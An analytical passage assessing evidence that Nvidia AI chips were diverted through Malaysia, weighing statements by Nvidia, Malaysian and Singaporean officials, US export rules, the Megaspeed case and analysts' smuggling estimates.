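Nvidia has given several different assurances about diversion. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he saw no evidence of it, but this is reassuring only if Nvidia would have detected diversion. After Nvidia's site checks left about 50,000 of Megaspeed's GPUs unaccounted for, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and in November 2026 Huang said it had "counted every one".

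The later statements depend on how good the count was. Grunewald cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. There could be an innocent explanation, such as Megaspeed renting space through another tenant. The Gigabyte rack is more direct evidence against the original claim.

Malaysian ministers at first promised closer checks but later became more defensive. In March 2025 the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the *Financial Times* that the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. *Fortune* reported that he had formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten rules for data centres. His successor, Johari Ghani, said on 10 November 2026 that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence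 or a formal request from any foreign authority".

On 13 November, the day the trade ministry announced its customs check, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there had been no indication of Megaspeed moving chips out of Malaysia, Teoh reports. That is weak evidence if officials have only just started looking. Waiting for a foreign request was also a poor test, because US authorities could suspect diversion without contacting Malaysia. Singapore said on 12 November that it had received "limited information or assistance" from US authorities in its own 2025 investigation.

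At the time of the first airport seizure, in June 2026, a Malaysian customs official told The Straits Times that smugglers had listed Malaysia as a transit destination to get around restrictions. This supports the view that smugglers use the country, but it doesn't implicate Speedmatrix.

By early 2025, members of the U.S. Congress were treating the gap in Nvidia's accounts between Singapore's share of revenue and its share of shipments as a sign of possible transshipment to China, according to the Taipei Times. Billing addresses are a good explanation for the gap, but they don't explain the servers in the Singapore fraud case.

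US officials have since relied more on investigations and on the risk of diversion. BIS's rule of November 2026 describes Malaysia as a higher-than-normal risk, but that description could fit whether smugglers took 1% of the imports or 30%. Officials still have to reconcile their suspicions about Megaspeed with Nvidia's later counts. The import surge itself is not proof of diversion either, because the growth of Malaysia's data centres could explain some of it.

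Independent analysts disagree mostly about how much smuggling goes undetected. In April 2025 Heim suggested innocent reasons for the surge, and a month later TrendForce reported the question of whether Malaysia was becoming a transshipment hub. Grunewald and Fist assumed that the public cases were a small part of the total, as Epoch AI later did. C4ADS traced $13.4 million of shipments, but this figure includes only openly named chips, so it doesn't contradict that assumption.

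The analysts' estimates also depend heavily on a few unproven cases. If Nvidia did find every Megaspeed GPU, removing that case from the hand calculation would cut the diversion estimate from about 610,000 to 430,000 H100-equivalents. Grunewald himself describes the evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips as "thinner" than the evidence that it rented them to Chinese companies.
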